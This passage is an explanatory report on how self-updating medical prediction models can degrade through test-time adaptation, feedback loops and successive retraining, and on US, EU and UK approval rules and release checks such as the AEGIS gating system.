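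In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, re-estimating μ and σ raised the small network's F1 from 0.725 to 0.772. Re-estimating them from a single image from the new scanner, containing about 30 cells, lowered F1 to 0.715. Small samples make the estimates noisy and may also be unbalanced. If most of a batch shows tumours, the batch's mean reflects the tumours as well as the scanner, so subtracting it removes part of the evidence for cancer.

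Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, also adjust γ and β, which make up less than 1% of a network's parameters. Their method uses *entropy minimization*, which means changing the network so that its predictions become more confident. For each batch of images, the software:

1. re-estimates μ and σ and makes its predictions;
2. calculates how a small change in each γ and β would affect the predictions' average entropy;
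3. moves each γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers it, and uses the new values for the next batch.

The argument for this is that confident predictions are more often right. On a standard test with blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged photographs, re-estimating μ and σ alone gave an error rate of 49.9%, and Tent reduced it to 44.0%. But Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8% when used to adapt a network trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers.

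Results on medical images are just as mixed. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods*, tested 20 methods on seven tasks of outlining organs or lesions. They scored each outline by its overlap with an expert's, where 1 is perfect. At least 17 methods improved lung outlines on chest X-rays, but only six improved gland outlines on tissue slides. Tent raised the lung score from 0.909 to 0.933 but lowered the gland score from 0.803 to 0.789.

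Results also depend on settings such as step size. In Gao and colleagues' tests, Tent raised F1 slightly, from 0.772 to 0.777. With steps ten times as large, F1 fell to 0.726, which erased the gain from re-estimating μ and σ. A hospital without outcome data can't tell which step size is helping.

### Collapse to one class

Entropy minimization can end with the model giving every patient the same diagnosis. Suppose a network gives 85 of 100 tissue images a 30% probability of tumour and the other 15 a 70% probability, and the software can change only one constant, which it adds to every image's log odds. For an image with probability p and log odds z, entropy changes at a rate of −z × p(1 − p) as the constant rises. Raising the constant therefore makes the predictions for the 15 images more confident, while lowering it does the same for the 85. The rates for individual images in the two groups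 are equal in size, so the larger group determines the direction. Minimizing total entropy lowers the constant, which reduces the predicted probability of tumour for all 100 images.

| Constant added | The 85 images | The 15 images | Images classified as tumour | Average entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30% | 70% | 15 | 0.88 bits |
| −1 | 14% | 46% | 0 | 0.64 bits |
| −3 | 2% | 10% | 0 | 0.20 bits |

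By its own measure the method is succeeding, yet the network now misses every tumour.

In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in breast tissue images from five hospitals. They trained a network at one hospital and used entropy minimization to adapt it at others. At one new hospital, where 50.2% of the images showed tumours, adaptation raised the share classified as tumour from 37.2% to 47.6%. At another, where the true share was 50.4%, the share classified as tumour fell from 15.0% to zero. They explain that differences in that hospital's images had put many tumours on the wrong side of the network's decision boundary before adaptation began, and that entropy minimization then pulled the tumour and non-tumour images on that side closer together.

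An average can hide such failures. Across all pairs of hospitals, Tent raised balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) from 87.4% to 87.9%, but for a substantial fraction of the pairs, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

As a remedy, Nielen and colleagues propose giving each predicted class the same total influence. In the example above, the 15 images would count as much as the 85, so the two pulls would cancel and the constant would stay at 0. On the breast tissue images, this raised balanced accuracy to 96.5%, with no collapse. On mammograms, accuracy rose only from 59.4% to 62.7%.

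About half of the breast tissue images showed tumours, which suits a method that balances the classes. In a screening programme where 2% of images show cancer, the same weighting could let a few false alarms strongly influence the model. Nielen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may do worse when the classes arrive unevenly. In a test on ordinary photographs, the standard version with one network reached 64% accuracy when the classes were mixed and 42% when the photographs arrived mostly one class at a time. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists a related safeguard, SHOT, which rewards variety among the predictions in a batch. That reward is greatest when all diagnoses are equally common, so SHOT is also poorly suited to rare diseases.

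Adaptation can also fail when each batch contains a single image. In the photograph tests, a method called ROID raised accuracy from 31% to 47% in the standard setting. When images arrived one at a time, its accuracy was only 0.1%, which is what random guessing among 1,000 classes would achieve. Many hospital systems process scans one at a time, so a vendor's results on large mixed batches may be a poor guide to performance in those systems.

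### Long runs and resets

Errors can also build up over time. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested adaptation methods on long streams of photographs in which the damage to the images kept changing. All but one of the methods, including some designed to resist collapse, eventually did worse than a model that never adapted. Restoring the original model at regular intervals did at least as well as the best of them.

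Later methods try to choose more carefully when to reset the model. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets it when the entropy or the mix of its predictions drifts too far. In runs of a million images, this gained two to three percentage points over resetting at regular intervals. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) resets only part of the network, so that the network keeps some of what it has learned.

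Collapse can come well before a million scans, which a hospital doing 100 a day would take 27 years to reach. In one of Nielen and colleagues' tests, it took a few hundred batches of 64 photographs. A pathology laboratory can reach that many images quickly, because it can cut thousands from a single slide. Resetting the model regularly limits how long a bad adaptation lasts, though patients seen before the reset still get the bad predictions. A reset takes little effort and needs no new approval, because it restores a model that someone has already approved.

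### Growing confidence in wrong answers

Even without collapse, entropy minimization tends to damage calibration. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) ran Tent on photographs with one constant type of noise. The calibration error tripled because the model became overconfident, and it kept rising even though the type of noise stayed the same. Lowering entropy pushes every prediction further from 50%, whether or not it is correct, because the formula −z × p(1 − p) doesn't include the true label. *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025) replaces entropy with an objective based on energy scores and reports that calibration error fell as adaptation continued.

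Overconfidence also disables safeguards that depend on confidence. Suppose the hospital in the tissue example sends a case to a pathologist whenever the network's confidence is below 80%. Before adaptation, confidence is 70% for all 100 images, so a pathologist sees every one. Once the constant reaches −3, the network answers "normal" for all 100 with at least 90% confidence, and the pathologist sees none. A monitor that estimates accuracy from average confidence would show estimated accuracy rising from 70% to about 97%. OOD scores based on the network's outputs can fail in the same way.

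As a safeguard, some adaptation methods learn only from confident predictions. The survey names SoTTA and RoTTA, which use confidence or uncertainty scores to choose which images to learn from. This filter keeps out ambiguous images, but it can still let through an image that the network confidently gets wrong.

A hospital can avoid part of this problem by running a frozen copy of the original model alongside the adapted one and basing deferral and alarms on the frozen copy. In the tissue example, the frozen copy's confidence would still be 70%, and all 100 images would still go to a pathologist. The frozen copy can also be overconfident on unfamiliar images, but adaptation can't increase its overconfidence.

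## How repeated updating can make a model worse

Outcomes can reveal changes in risk that inputs can't. But if clinicians act on a model's predictions, the outcomes partly reflect the model's influence. This can distort refitting as well as monitoring. Errors from refitting then become part of the next version of the model and affect how clinicians treat new patients.

### Refitting on outcomes the model has changed

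*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) analyses *naive updating*, in which developers keep refitting a model to the latest patients' inputs and outcomes and ignore the treatment in between. For example, a model of emergency hospital admission may give high scores to patients on a risky drug. Doctors take those patients off the drug, and fewer of them need admission. Developers then fit the next version to the original prescriptions and the later admissions, so it underestimates the drug's danger. Once it replaces the old version, doctors have less reason to stop the drug.

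Let f be a patient's risk given their condition after any treatment, x the recorded inputs, and u the relevant facts that the model doesn't use, such as blood pressure. Developers fit version 0 before doctors have any score, and they fit each later version e to patients whom doctors treated using version e − 1:

ρ₀(x) = average of f(x, u)

ρ_e(x) = average of f(g(ρ_(e−1)(x), x), g*(ρ_(e−1)(x), u))

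The averages run over the possible values of u. The functions g and g* describe how treatment in response to a score changes x and u, though some inputs, such as age, stay the same. For any one set of inputs, the second line has the form ρ_e = h(ρ_(e−1)). A higher score leads to more treatment and therefore a lower risk, so h slopes downwards and has exactly one fixed point, a value z for which h(z) = z. At z, the model correctly predicts the risk that remains after doctors have responded to its prediction.

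Theorem 1 of the paper concerns whether the scores reach that point. If the slope of h at z is −1 or steeper, they never settle unless they start exactly at z, and they end up alternating between two values. (At exactly −1 this is slightly too strong, because a curved h can still settle slowly.) The scores do settle if they enter a range that h maps into itself and in which

√(k₁k₃) + √(k₂k₄) < 1

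Here k₁ and k₂ limit how strongly x and u respond to a small change in the score, and k₃ and k₄ limit how strongly risk responds to a small change in x and u. All four are sums of squares over the individual features. By the chain rule, the slope of h is a sum of products of these responses, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its size can't exceed the left-hand side. If the left-hand side is below 1, each update brings successive scores closer together, so they converge.

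The theorem assumes unlimited data, an unchanging population and doctors who always respond to a score the same way, so the problem can occur without noise or drift.

A simple case shows both behaviours. A group of patients has an untreated risk of 0.6, meaning their risk without any treatment prompted by the score. Each new score is 0.6 − k × the old score, so the slope of h is −k.

| Version | Score if k = 0.5 | Score if k = 1 |
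| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4125 | 0.60 |
| Long run | 0.40 | 0.60 and 0 in turn |

With k = 0.5, the scores settle at 0.6/1.5 = 0.4, which understates the untreated risk by 20 percentage points. If the hospital had kept version 0, its score of 0.6 would have led to enough treatment to hold the actual risk at 30%. The settled score leads to less treatment and an actual risk of 40%, so 100 more of every 1,000 patients have the outcome. With k = 1, version 0 would have prevented every outcome, but under naive updating 60% of patients have the outcome in every second round.

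Ordinary checks favour the wrong version. Version 0 predicts 60%, but only 30% of patients have the outcome while it is in use, so it would set off a calibration alarm. Version 1 predicts 30% and would score much better on the same patients. The settled score of 0.4 matches the outcomes exactly and raises no alarm. The regret bounds on Bayesian updating don't help either, because they measure loss on these same altered outcomes.

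Naive updating can also make a better method look worse. In a simulation by Liley and colleagues, a crude model with only two possible scores was off from patients' true risk by 12.4 percentage points on average, while logistic regression fitted to untreated patients was off by 5.6. When they fitted logistic regression to patients whose treatment had followed the crude model, it was off from the untreated risk by 21.5 points, and a hospital could easily blame the method for an error that came from the training data.

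### When a poor prognosis means less treatment

Doctors don't always give more treatment to patients at higher risk. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that uses a model to decide who gets ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. The hospital offers it only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. That patient and others like them don't get ECMO, and they die. After being retrained on these deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance of survival for such patients.

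In this case h slopes upwards, because a more pessimistic prediction leads to a worse outcome, and retraining reinforces the error. ECMO may later improve enough to save such patients, but the hospital's records can't show this because none of these patients receive it.

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that even when self-fulfilling predictions of this kind don't change the outcome, they prevent people from learning whether the predictions were right. Some transplant patients who died without ECMO would have died with it too, but their records look the same as those of patients it would have saved.

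### Retraining in simulated intensive care

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) estimated the size of such effects in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, using records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They simulated clinicians using a model, varying how often they followed it and how well the resulting treatment worked. The results are for a fixed sensitivity of 90%.

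| Scenario | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Retrain a mortality model once after use | Its specificity fell by 9% to 39% |
| Build a mortality model after a kidney-injury model has been in use | Its specificity fell by 8% to 15% |
| Use mortality and kidney-injury models at the same time | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

The first result probably occurs because successful treatment adds many patients to the records who had alarming signs but survived. A model retrained on those records gives the signs less weight, so it has to flag many more survivors to still identify 90% of deaths.

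The second result means that a model can be contaminated before anyone has used it. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that preventing one complication can also prevent a death that would have followed, which changes the data for any later mortality model. When two models run together, acting on one model's prediction makes the other model's prediction out of date, so the second model needs fresh measurements. A hospital that tracks only the alerts of the model it is retraining would miss both effects.

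The ranges are wide, probably because the results depend heavily on how closely clinicians follow the model and how well treatment works, which hospitals rarely know in advance. The simulations cover only yes-or-no predictions from tabular data. They are good evidence that one retraining can do serious damage, but they don't show how often this happens in real hospitals.

### Labels that follow the model

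A model that reads scans can change the diagnosis on record, though it doesn't change whether the patient has a tumour. Clinicians sometimes follow wrong advice, as the autism study described earlier suggests. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a type of feedback loop in which a model's training or test data depend on decisions that people made using its earlier predictions.

If clinicians follow the model only sometimes, retraining still reduces its errors, but more slowly the more often they follow it. Suppose a model detects 40% of faint tumours and radiologists working alone would detect 60%. If they copy the model's answer in half of cases, the labels include 50% of the tumours, and a new version trained to match those labels closes half the gap between the model and the radiologists. If they copy it in 90% of cases, closing half the gap takes seven rounds of retraining.

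The errors grow if radiologists look only at the scans the model flags. Suppose the model flags 80 of 100 cancers, radiologists confirm 90% of those, and the software records every other scan as normal. If each new version finds only as many cancers as the labels contained, the next three versions find 72, 65 and 58. The measured sensitivity of every version is 100%, because every cancer on record is one that the model flagged. Some missed cancers will eventually cause symptoms and be diagnosed, which will correct the record, but that may take years. The random second readings that a monitor needs would also supply labels that the model hasn't influenced, provided the reader can't see the model's answer.

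### Retraining on the newest patients

Retraining can cause problems even without feedback. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of updating a logistic regression that predicted whether a patient would have more than three episodes of severely high blood sugar in a week. The study covered 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes, using four US datasets with about 11,300 weekly records from glucose monitors. It divided each dataset into six periods, with each patient in only one period.

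The sensitivity gap in the table is the difference between two groups, such as boys and girls, in the share of high-risk weeks the model caught. Arbitrariness measures how often models fitted to resampled data disagree about the same patient.

| Training data | AUC | Gap by sex | Gap by age | Gap by parents' education | Gap by income | Arbitrariness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First period only (never retrained) | 0.59–0.62 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.10–0.11 |
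| Latest period only | 0.60–0.61 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Random sample of all past data | 0.64–0.65 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.09–0.10 |
| All past data | 0.64–0.65 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.07–0.08 |

Bilionis and colleagues conclude that retraining on the latest period alone consistently widened the gaps between groups and made predictions less stable. Their averages support this only in part. This method gave wider gaps for age, education and income than using all past data did, but it gave the narrowest gap between the sexes of any method. Never retraining gave gaps at least as wide for every characteristic except age, though in some datasets and periods not retraining did better than an update.

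The random sample was about as large as one period's data but gave a clearly higher AUC than the latest period did, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. Each period contained only about 17 to 30 patients per dataset on average, while a random sample of weeks could include many more. A program that retrains on last month's patients at a small hospital would face the same problem.

Instability also affected some groups more than others. More than a fifth of predictions changed between successive versions for 5.4% of patients from lower-income households, compared with 3.6% of those from higher-income ones. The figures were 4.2% for older children and 1.3% for younger ones. The model was weak throughout. The study didn't simulate any effect of its predictions on treatment, so any problems from feedback would add to these.

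### Small losses that each pass a test

A sequence of updates can also make a model steadily worse even if each one passes a test. Drug researchers call a similar problem *bio-creep*. In a *non-inferiority* trial, a new drug passes if it is at most slightly worse than the current one. If it then becomes the standard for the next trial, small losses can add up.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated how a series of acceptable updates can make software worse. An update was acceptable if it improved either sensitivity or specificity and lowered the other by no more than five percentage points. Each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that was lowered alternated. If a model starts at 79% on both, the first update changes them to 76.5%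 and 80.25%, and the second brings both to 77.75%. Each update is acceptable, but after two the model is worse on both measures.

When the software compared each proposed update only with the version in use, it approved about nine over 200 rounds. Sensitivity and specificity both ended at about 72%, down from 79% for the original model.

One remedy is to compare every proposal with the first version. This limits how far a model can fall below its starting point, but it doesn't protect later gains. In this simulation, it kept sensitivity and specificity at about 78%. In another simulation, the proposals improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. The first version had a sensitivity and specificity of only 70%, so a proposal could be much worse than the version in use and still pass. The final model averaged 75% on both measures, while comparing proposals with the version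 in use gave 80%.

Feng and colleagues therefore also tested rules that compare each proposal with every version approved so far and limit the expected number of bad approvals. These rules gave about 78% in the first simulation and 80% in the second, but they were slower to accept good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the run was 75% with the stricter of these rules and 77% with a rule that compared proposals only with the version in use.

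These rules assume that the better of two versions today will still be better tomorrow. The team also simulated proposals that were worse on average but looked better at certain times. The strict rule approved some of them, and final sensitivity was 63%, compared with 77% for the original model. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that such safeguards control errors only if the data distribution stays the same. This is a serious limit, because hospitals update models mostly because their data have changed. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the model thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

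None of these comparisons would detect feedback, since an update that understates untreated risk can beat all its predecessors on treated patients.

### Leaving some patients without a score

The most direct way to learn untreated risk is to withhold the score from a random group of patients, give them the usual care, and fit the next version to their outcomes alone. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, work out how large this group should be. With N patients in total and n held out, the total cost is

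k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

where k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n patients. A larger group leaves more people without a score but gives everyone else a better one.

Their example is a score that doctors use early in pregnancy to decide who should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication involving high blood pressure. Using synthetic data that resemble the original, they estimate that the best size for 400,000 pregnancies over five years is 10,271 women (90% interval 8,103 to 12,438), or about 2.6%. A second method gave 13,313 with almost the same expected number of cases, so the exact size matters little.

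On their figures, the held-out women would have roughly 15 to 35 more cases of pre-eclampsia than if they had been scored. That is few compared with the 8,172 cases expected overall, but these women face the extra risk while later patients benefit.

Small hospitals would need to hold out a larger share of their patients. If a model's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of patients held out, the best number to hold out grows with the square root of the total number of patients. A hospital with 4,000 pregnancies instead of 400,000 would then hold out about 1,000 women, a quarter of the total.

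Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that refusing to hold anyone out can be the less ethical choice, because inaccurate scores then affect everyone. They prove that as the population grows, the excess harm per patient can fall towards zero with held-out groups, but not if developers never update, update naively or use any other method that stays biased. The proof assumes that risk drifts gradually and that harm is proportional to the score's squared error.

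The argument for withholding the score from a held-out group of patients is strongest for conditions such as tooth decay, where going without a score does little harm. It is much weaker for a sepsis alert that staff already rely on, and held-out groups are impossible where every patient must have a score. Doctors may also learn which patients the model tends to flag and treat similar held-out patients as if they had been flagged. Assigning whole groups of doctors to work with or without the score can reduce this effect. Software can select the patients and fit the new version on its own, but people have to decide whether to withhold the score, because doing so may harm some patients.

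### Correcting for treatment or keeping the old score

Hospitals that won't withhold scores can try to account for the model's influence. Vaid's team recommend recording which patients' care a model affected. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving those patients' outcomes less weight in retraining, though this leaves less data to learn from.

Discarding treated patients can introduce a new bias, because doctors choose whom to treat. For example, suppose 1,000 patients have a correct score of 60%, and doctors treat the 500 who look sickest. If the risk without treatment is 80% for those 500 and 40% for the rest, a model fitted only to the untreated patients would predict 40% for everyone. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that, for this reason, patients who had a score but no treatment can't replace a held-out group.

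A causal model keeps the treated patients and estimates what would have happened to them without treatment. In the example with an untreated risk of 0.6 and k = 0.5, developers who know k can add 0.5 × the old score to the observed risk and recover 0.6 every time. If they assume k is 0.4, the scores settle at 0.6/(1 + 0.5 − 0.4), or about 0.55. If they assume 0.6, the scores settle at about 0.67. A moderately wrong correction is much better than none, which would give 0.4. But k is as hard to estimate from ordinary records as the treatment effects needed for monitoring. A randomised trial would help, but Balcarcel and colleagues point out that trials can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

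Another option is to fix in advance what doctors do at each score, such as stopping a certain drug whenever the predicted risk exceeds 50%. Developers then know how treatment changed each patient's recorded inputs. This takes away doctors' discretion, and Liley and colleagues note that it may bring the software under medical device regulation.

General practitioners in Scotland have been able to see version 3 of SPARRA, a nationally used score that predicts emergency admission within a year, since about 2012. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) built version 4 from the records of about 4.8 million residents between 2013 and 2018, so version 3 may have influenced its training data. As a remedy, they propose showing doctors whichever of the two scores is higher. In their tests, this made the AUC and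 calibration slightly worse.

In the worked example, taking the higher score would keep the prediction at the correct 0.6 instead of letting it fall to 0.3. But this rule can also hide real changes in risk. If the untreated risk rose to 0.8, a refit would give 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and if it fell to 0.3, the refit would give 0. Doctors would still see 0.6 in both cases. For patients whose treatment works well, taking the higher score has the same effect as keeping the old model.

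Keeping the old model may be reasonable when its performance is stable. The Scottish team trained a model on data up to May 2014 and applied it unchanged to patients' records as they stood on five dates from 2015 to 2017. They found no significant decline in its performance, so refitting it in those years would have risked contamination for little gain.

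## Approval rules and release checks for models that update themselves

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally has to file a new application with the FDA before making any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model often counts as such a change. If every retraining needed its own application, a model could never correct itself, however good its safeguards were.

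A *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP) removes that obstacle for changes the maker can describe in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* traces the idea to a 2019 FDA proposal, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. The maker submits the plan with the device, and the FDA authorizes both together. The maker can then make the listed changes without applying again.

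### What a US plan contains

The agency explained what it expects in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The FDA's August 2025 version, which is now current, keeps the same three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change. The 2024 text also asks how often changes will happen, whether every customer gets the same version, and whether people or software will put the changes into effect.
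- The *modification protocol* explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed in advance and deliver the update.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will limit the risks.

The device must keep its intended use, and the FDA recommends that changes be few, specific and testable by the maker. Retraining on new data from the same kind of patients and accepting images from another make of scanner can both qualify.

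A maker deviates from its plan if it doesn't or can't follow the plan. The FDA's examples include failed retraining and missed performance criteria. Selling a device that deviates from its plan is generally illegal, and the agency can seize the device or seek an injunction. But a maker may always decide not to make a planned change, so if a retrained model fails its tests, the safe course is to keep the old one.

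Plans may also cover changes that software makes by itself, though in the 2024 text the FDA promises only to "consider" them. It suggests that makers set "boundaries or guardrails" on the range of automatic updates, and recommends discussing them with the agency before applying. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* similarly describes the 2025 version as "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

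Some of the methods described earlier come with suitable limits. A plan could let software move a model's intercept by up to 0.3 in either direction, which would change every patient's odds by a factor of at most 1.35. It could also adopt a limit on Type I regret. A full refit is much harder to limit, because it can reorder patients in ways nobody has listed. Test-time adaptation is harder still, because the maker can't measure its effect on accuracy without outcomes.

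US quality rules require manufacturers to review and approve changes to a device's design. Software that updates itself can meet this requirement only if approving its update procedure in advance counts as approving each later change.

US law also has a safeguard against bio-creep. Many devices reach the market through *510(k) clearance*, in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorized before any changes under the plan. A series of slightly worse updates therefore can't lower the standard for the next product, unless the FDA has cleared the updated version in a later application.

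### How many devices have a plan

Few makers of medical AI devices use predetermined change control plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of the 794 devices, or 5.4%, had a plan. Dabek's team suspect that unidentified barriers remain. Some makers may not intend to update their devices.

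Public documents for 72% of the plans described all four elements examined: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and a scheme for notifying users. The other plans may cover the missing elements in confidential files, which hospitals can't read.

Of the plans with a notification scheme, 70% used changes to the label or instructions, 33% used a notice in the software and 30% used direct written notice to customers, with some using more than one method. Revised instructions are a poor way to announce a recalibration. At Mount Sinai, recalibrating the malnutrition model without changing its cut-off more than halved the share of malnourished patients it flagged, so hospitals need to be told about such an update before it happens.

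Probably no authorized device yet updates itself without human review. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes marketed AI devices as "generally locked" and names no exception.

An update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, shows how a plan works for a locked device. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the maker retrained the model and tested it on patients who were not in the training data. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity criteria as the original, and it could be at most slightly worse than the previous version in any patient subgroup. Together, the two comparisons guard against bio-creep without giving up recent gains.

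### Rules in the EU and Britain

Two laws apply to most medical AI in the European Union. The Medical Device Regulation covers safety and performance. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most devices that need approval from an independent assessor.

Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Changes that the maker defined in advance and documented at the first assessment are exempt. This exemption is meant for systems that keep learning. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the advance description must be. Makers of systems that keep learning must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This kind of feedback makes naive updating dangerous. The Act also requires makers to collect performance data for as long as a system is in use.

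These high-risk requirements don't apply to medical devices yet, because a law adopted in July 2026 delayed them until August 2028 (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026, *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*). The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to decide which of the requirements to limit because device law already gives equal protection.

EU medical device law has no equivalent of the US predetermined change control plan. An update that the AI Act would exempt from a new assessment can therefore still need one under the Medical Device Regulation. Freyer and colleagues report that the cost of reassessment often leads makers to sell models that never change. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding predetermined plans to device law, and negotiations were still under way in late August 2026.

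Freyer's team, which includes an employee of the device maker Philips, welcomes the proposal but objects that it covers only changes a maker can foresee, which excludes open-ended learning. The proposal does have this limit, but it is hard to see how a regulator could judge the safety of a change that nobody has described.

Hospitals that build their own models don't need an outside assessment as long as no equivalent product is on the market. The proposed reform would let them share these models with other hospitals in some circumstances, and keep using them for ten years after a commercial equivalent appears. Freyer and colleagues warn that the models could then stay in routine use for a long time without independent oversight. This lack of oversight matters most for self-updating models, because no outside assessor would question the update rule.

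In 2023, Britain's medicines regulator, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published principles for predetermined change plans. Makers should define changes clearly and verifiably under this guidance, which does not provide a route to authorisation. Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, reports that in 2026 the UK, the EU and the US were all shifting oversight from initial approval towards real-world use. For companies, this means conditional authorisation and duties to monitor their products. Harvey expects patients to benefit only if someone enforces and pays for the monitoring.

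### From a retrained model to a release

Afdideh and colleagues complain that US and EU rules tell makers what to do without telling them how. Neither set of rules fixes the measures that should trigger an update or a return to the old version, or the level of performance that is good enough. A careful release procedure would run roughly as follows:

1. Train the candidate on data that someone has checked, and keep a copy of the version in use.
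2. Test the candidate on a fixed set of patients who never enter the training data. Every version faces the same patients, so their results are comparable.
3. Test it on recent patients too, because the fixed set gradually stops resembling the people the hospital treats.
4. Compare it with both the current and the original version, overall and within each patient group.
5. Run it silently, so that it scores real patients but staff see only the old version's output.
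6. Release it at one site, watch the results, and then extend it to others.
7. Restore the previous version if performance falls below a limit set in advance.

The silent run can reveal faults that don't show up in stored records, such as a laboratory value that arrives an hour late or in different units, and it shows how many alerts the new version would produce. But measuring a sensitivity of about 75% to within five percentage points requires about 290 patients with the disease. If 9% of patients have it and the hospital sees 50 patients a day, that takes about nine weeks, plus the wait for the last outcomes. Even then, the hospital won't know how clinicians will respond to the new scores, and the outcomes will reflect treatment that the old version prompted.

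Restoring the old version of a model, known as *rollback*, means restoring its cut-offs and data processing too. The old model may flag far too many patients or far too few if the hospital uses it with a cut-off chosen for the new one. Rollback is an option only if the old version is still safe to use. Otherwise, the hospital has to switch the model off.

### AEGIS: release decisions made by software

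Afdideh and colleagues first released their proposal in March 2026 and published a revised version in October. AEGIS is a set of rules that turns much of this procedure into software. In each round, it adds a batch of new patients to the training data, retrains the model and tests the candidate on a fixed set. In their main example, which detects sepsis in intensive care, it then makes one of four decisions:

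- *Reject* if sensitivity is below 65%.
- *Clinical review* if the result is only just above that limit, if specificity is below 60%, or if sensitivity is more than 1.5 percentage points below that of the first approved model.
- *Conditional approval*, meaning release with closer monitoring, if between 30% and 70% of the monitored inputs have shifted.
- *Approve* otherwise.

A separate alarm sounds if the model already in use does badly on the newest patients or if more than 90% of the inputs have shifted. AEGIS can therefore warn about the old model whether it approves or rejects the new one. If it rejects the new model and the alarm has sounded for the old one, the hospital has no safe model to run.

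The team tried this with 20,336 patients from one hospital, 4,067 of whom formed the fixed set. Versions 0 to 5 used ordinary data. For the later versions, the team chose or altered the new data to trigger particular decisions.

| Version | New data | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | First training set | 72.3% | 93.3% | 0.922 | Approve |
| 5 | Ordinary patients | 75.3% | 92.9% | 0.924 | Approve |
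| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 80.9% | 88.1% | 0.922 | Conditional approval |
| 7 | Ordinary patients | 70.2% | 95.0% | 0.922 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 patients with distorted values | 69.7% | 95.6% | 0.920 | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | Ordinary patients | 82.4% | 85.6% | 0.919 | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 patients with corrupted values and diagnoses | 42.8% | 99.9% | 0.912 | Reject, with alarm |

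AEGIS correctly blocked version 10, which would have missed more than half of the sepsis cases. Version 10's AUC barely fell, so the corrupted data had mainly made the cut-off unsuitable. A release check that relied on the AUC would have approved this version.

Version 8 is more worrying because AEGIS approved it even though its sensitivity was lower than that of version 7, which had gone to human review. Its sensitivity was also 2.6 points below that of the first approved model, well beyond the 1.5-point tolerance. It passed because AEGIS ignores that comparison when the alarm sounds, on the grounds that a failing old model makes a replacement more urgent. But the alarm was triggered by 100 records with artificially distorted values. A software fault could produce similar records in a real hospital, which would then skip human review when its data were least trustworthy.

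AEGIS gave version 9 full approval even though its false alarm rate had more than doubled, from 6.7% of patients without sepsis under version 0 to 14.4%. In a ward where 9% of patients have sepsis, that is about 70 extra false alerts per 1,000 patients, which nurses would notice. The increase broke no rule because AEGIS compares only sensitivity with the first approved model and requires only that specificity stay above 60%.

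The subgroup check was also lenient. Sensitivity differed by up to 12 percentage points between age groups or between the sexes. Afdideh and colleagues call this disparity small, but 12 points is eight times the overall decline that sends a model to review.

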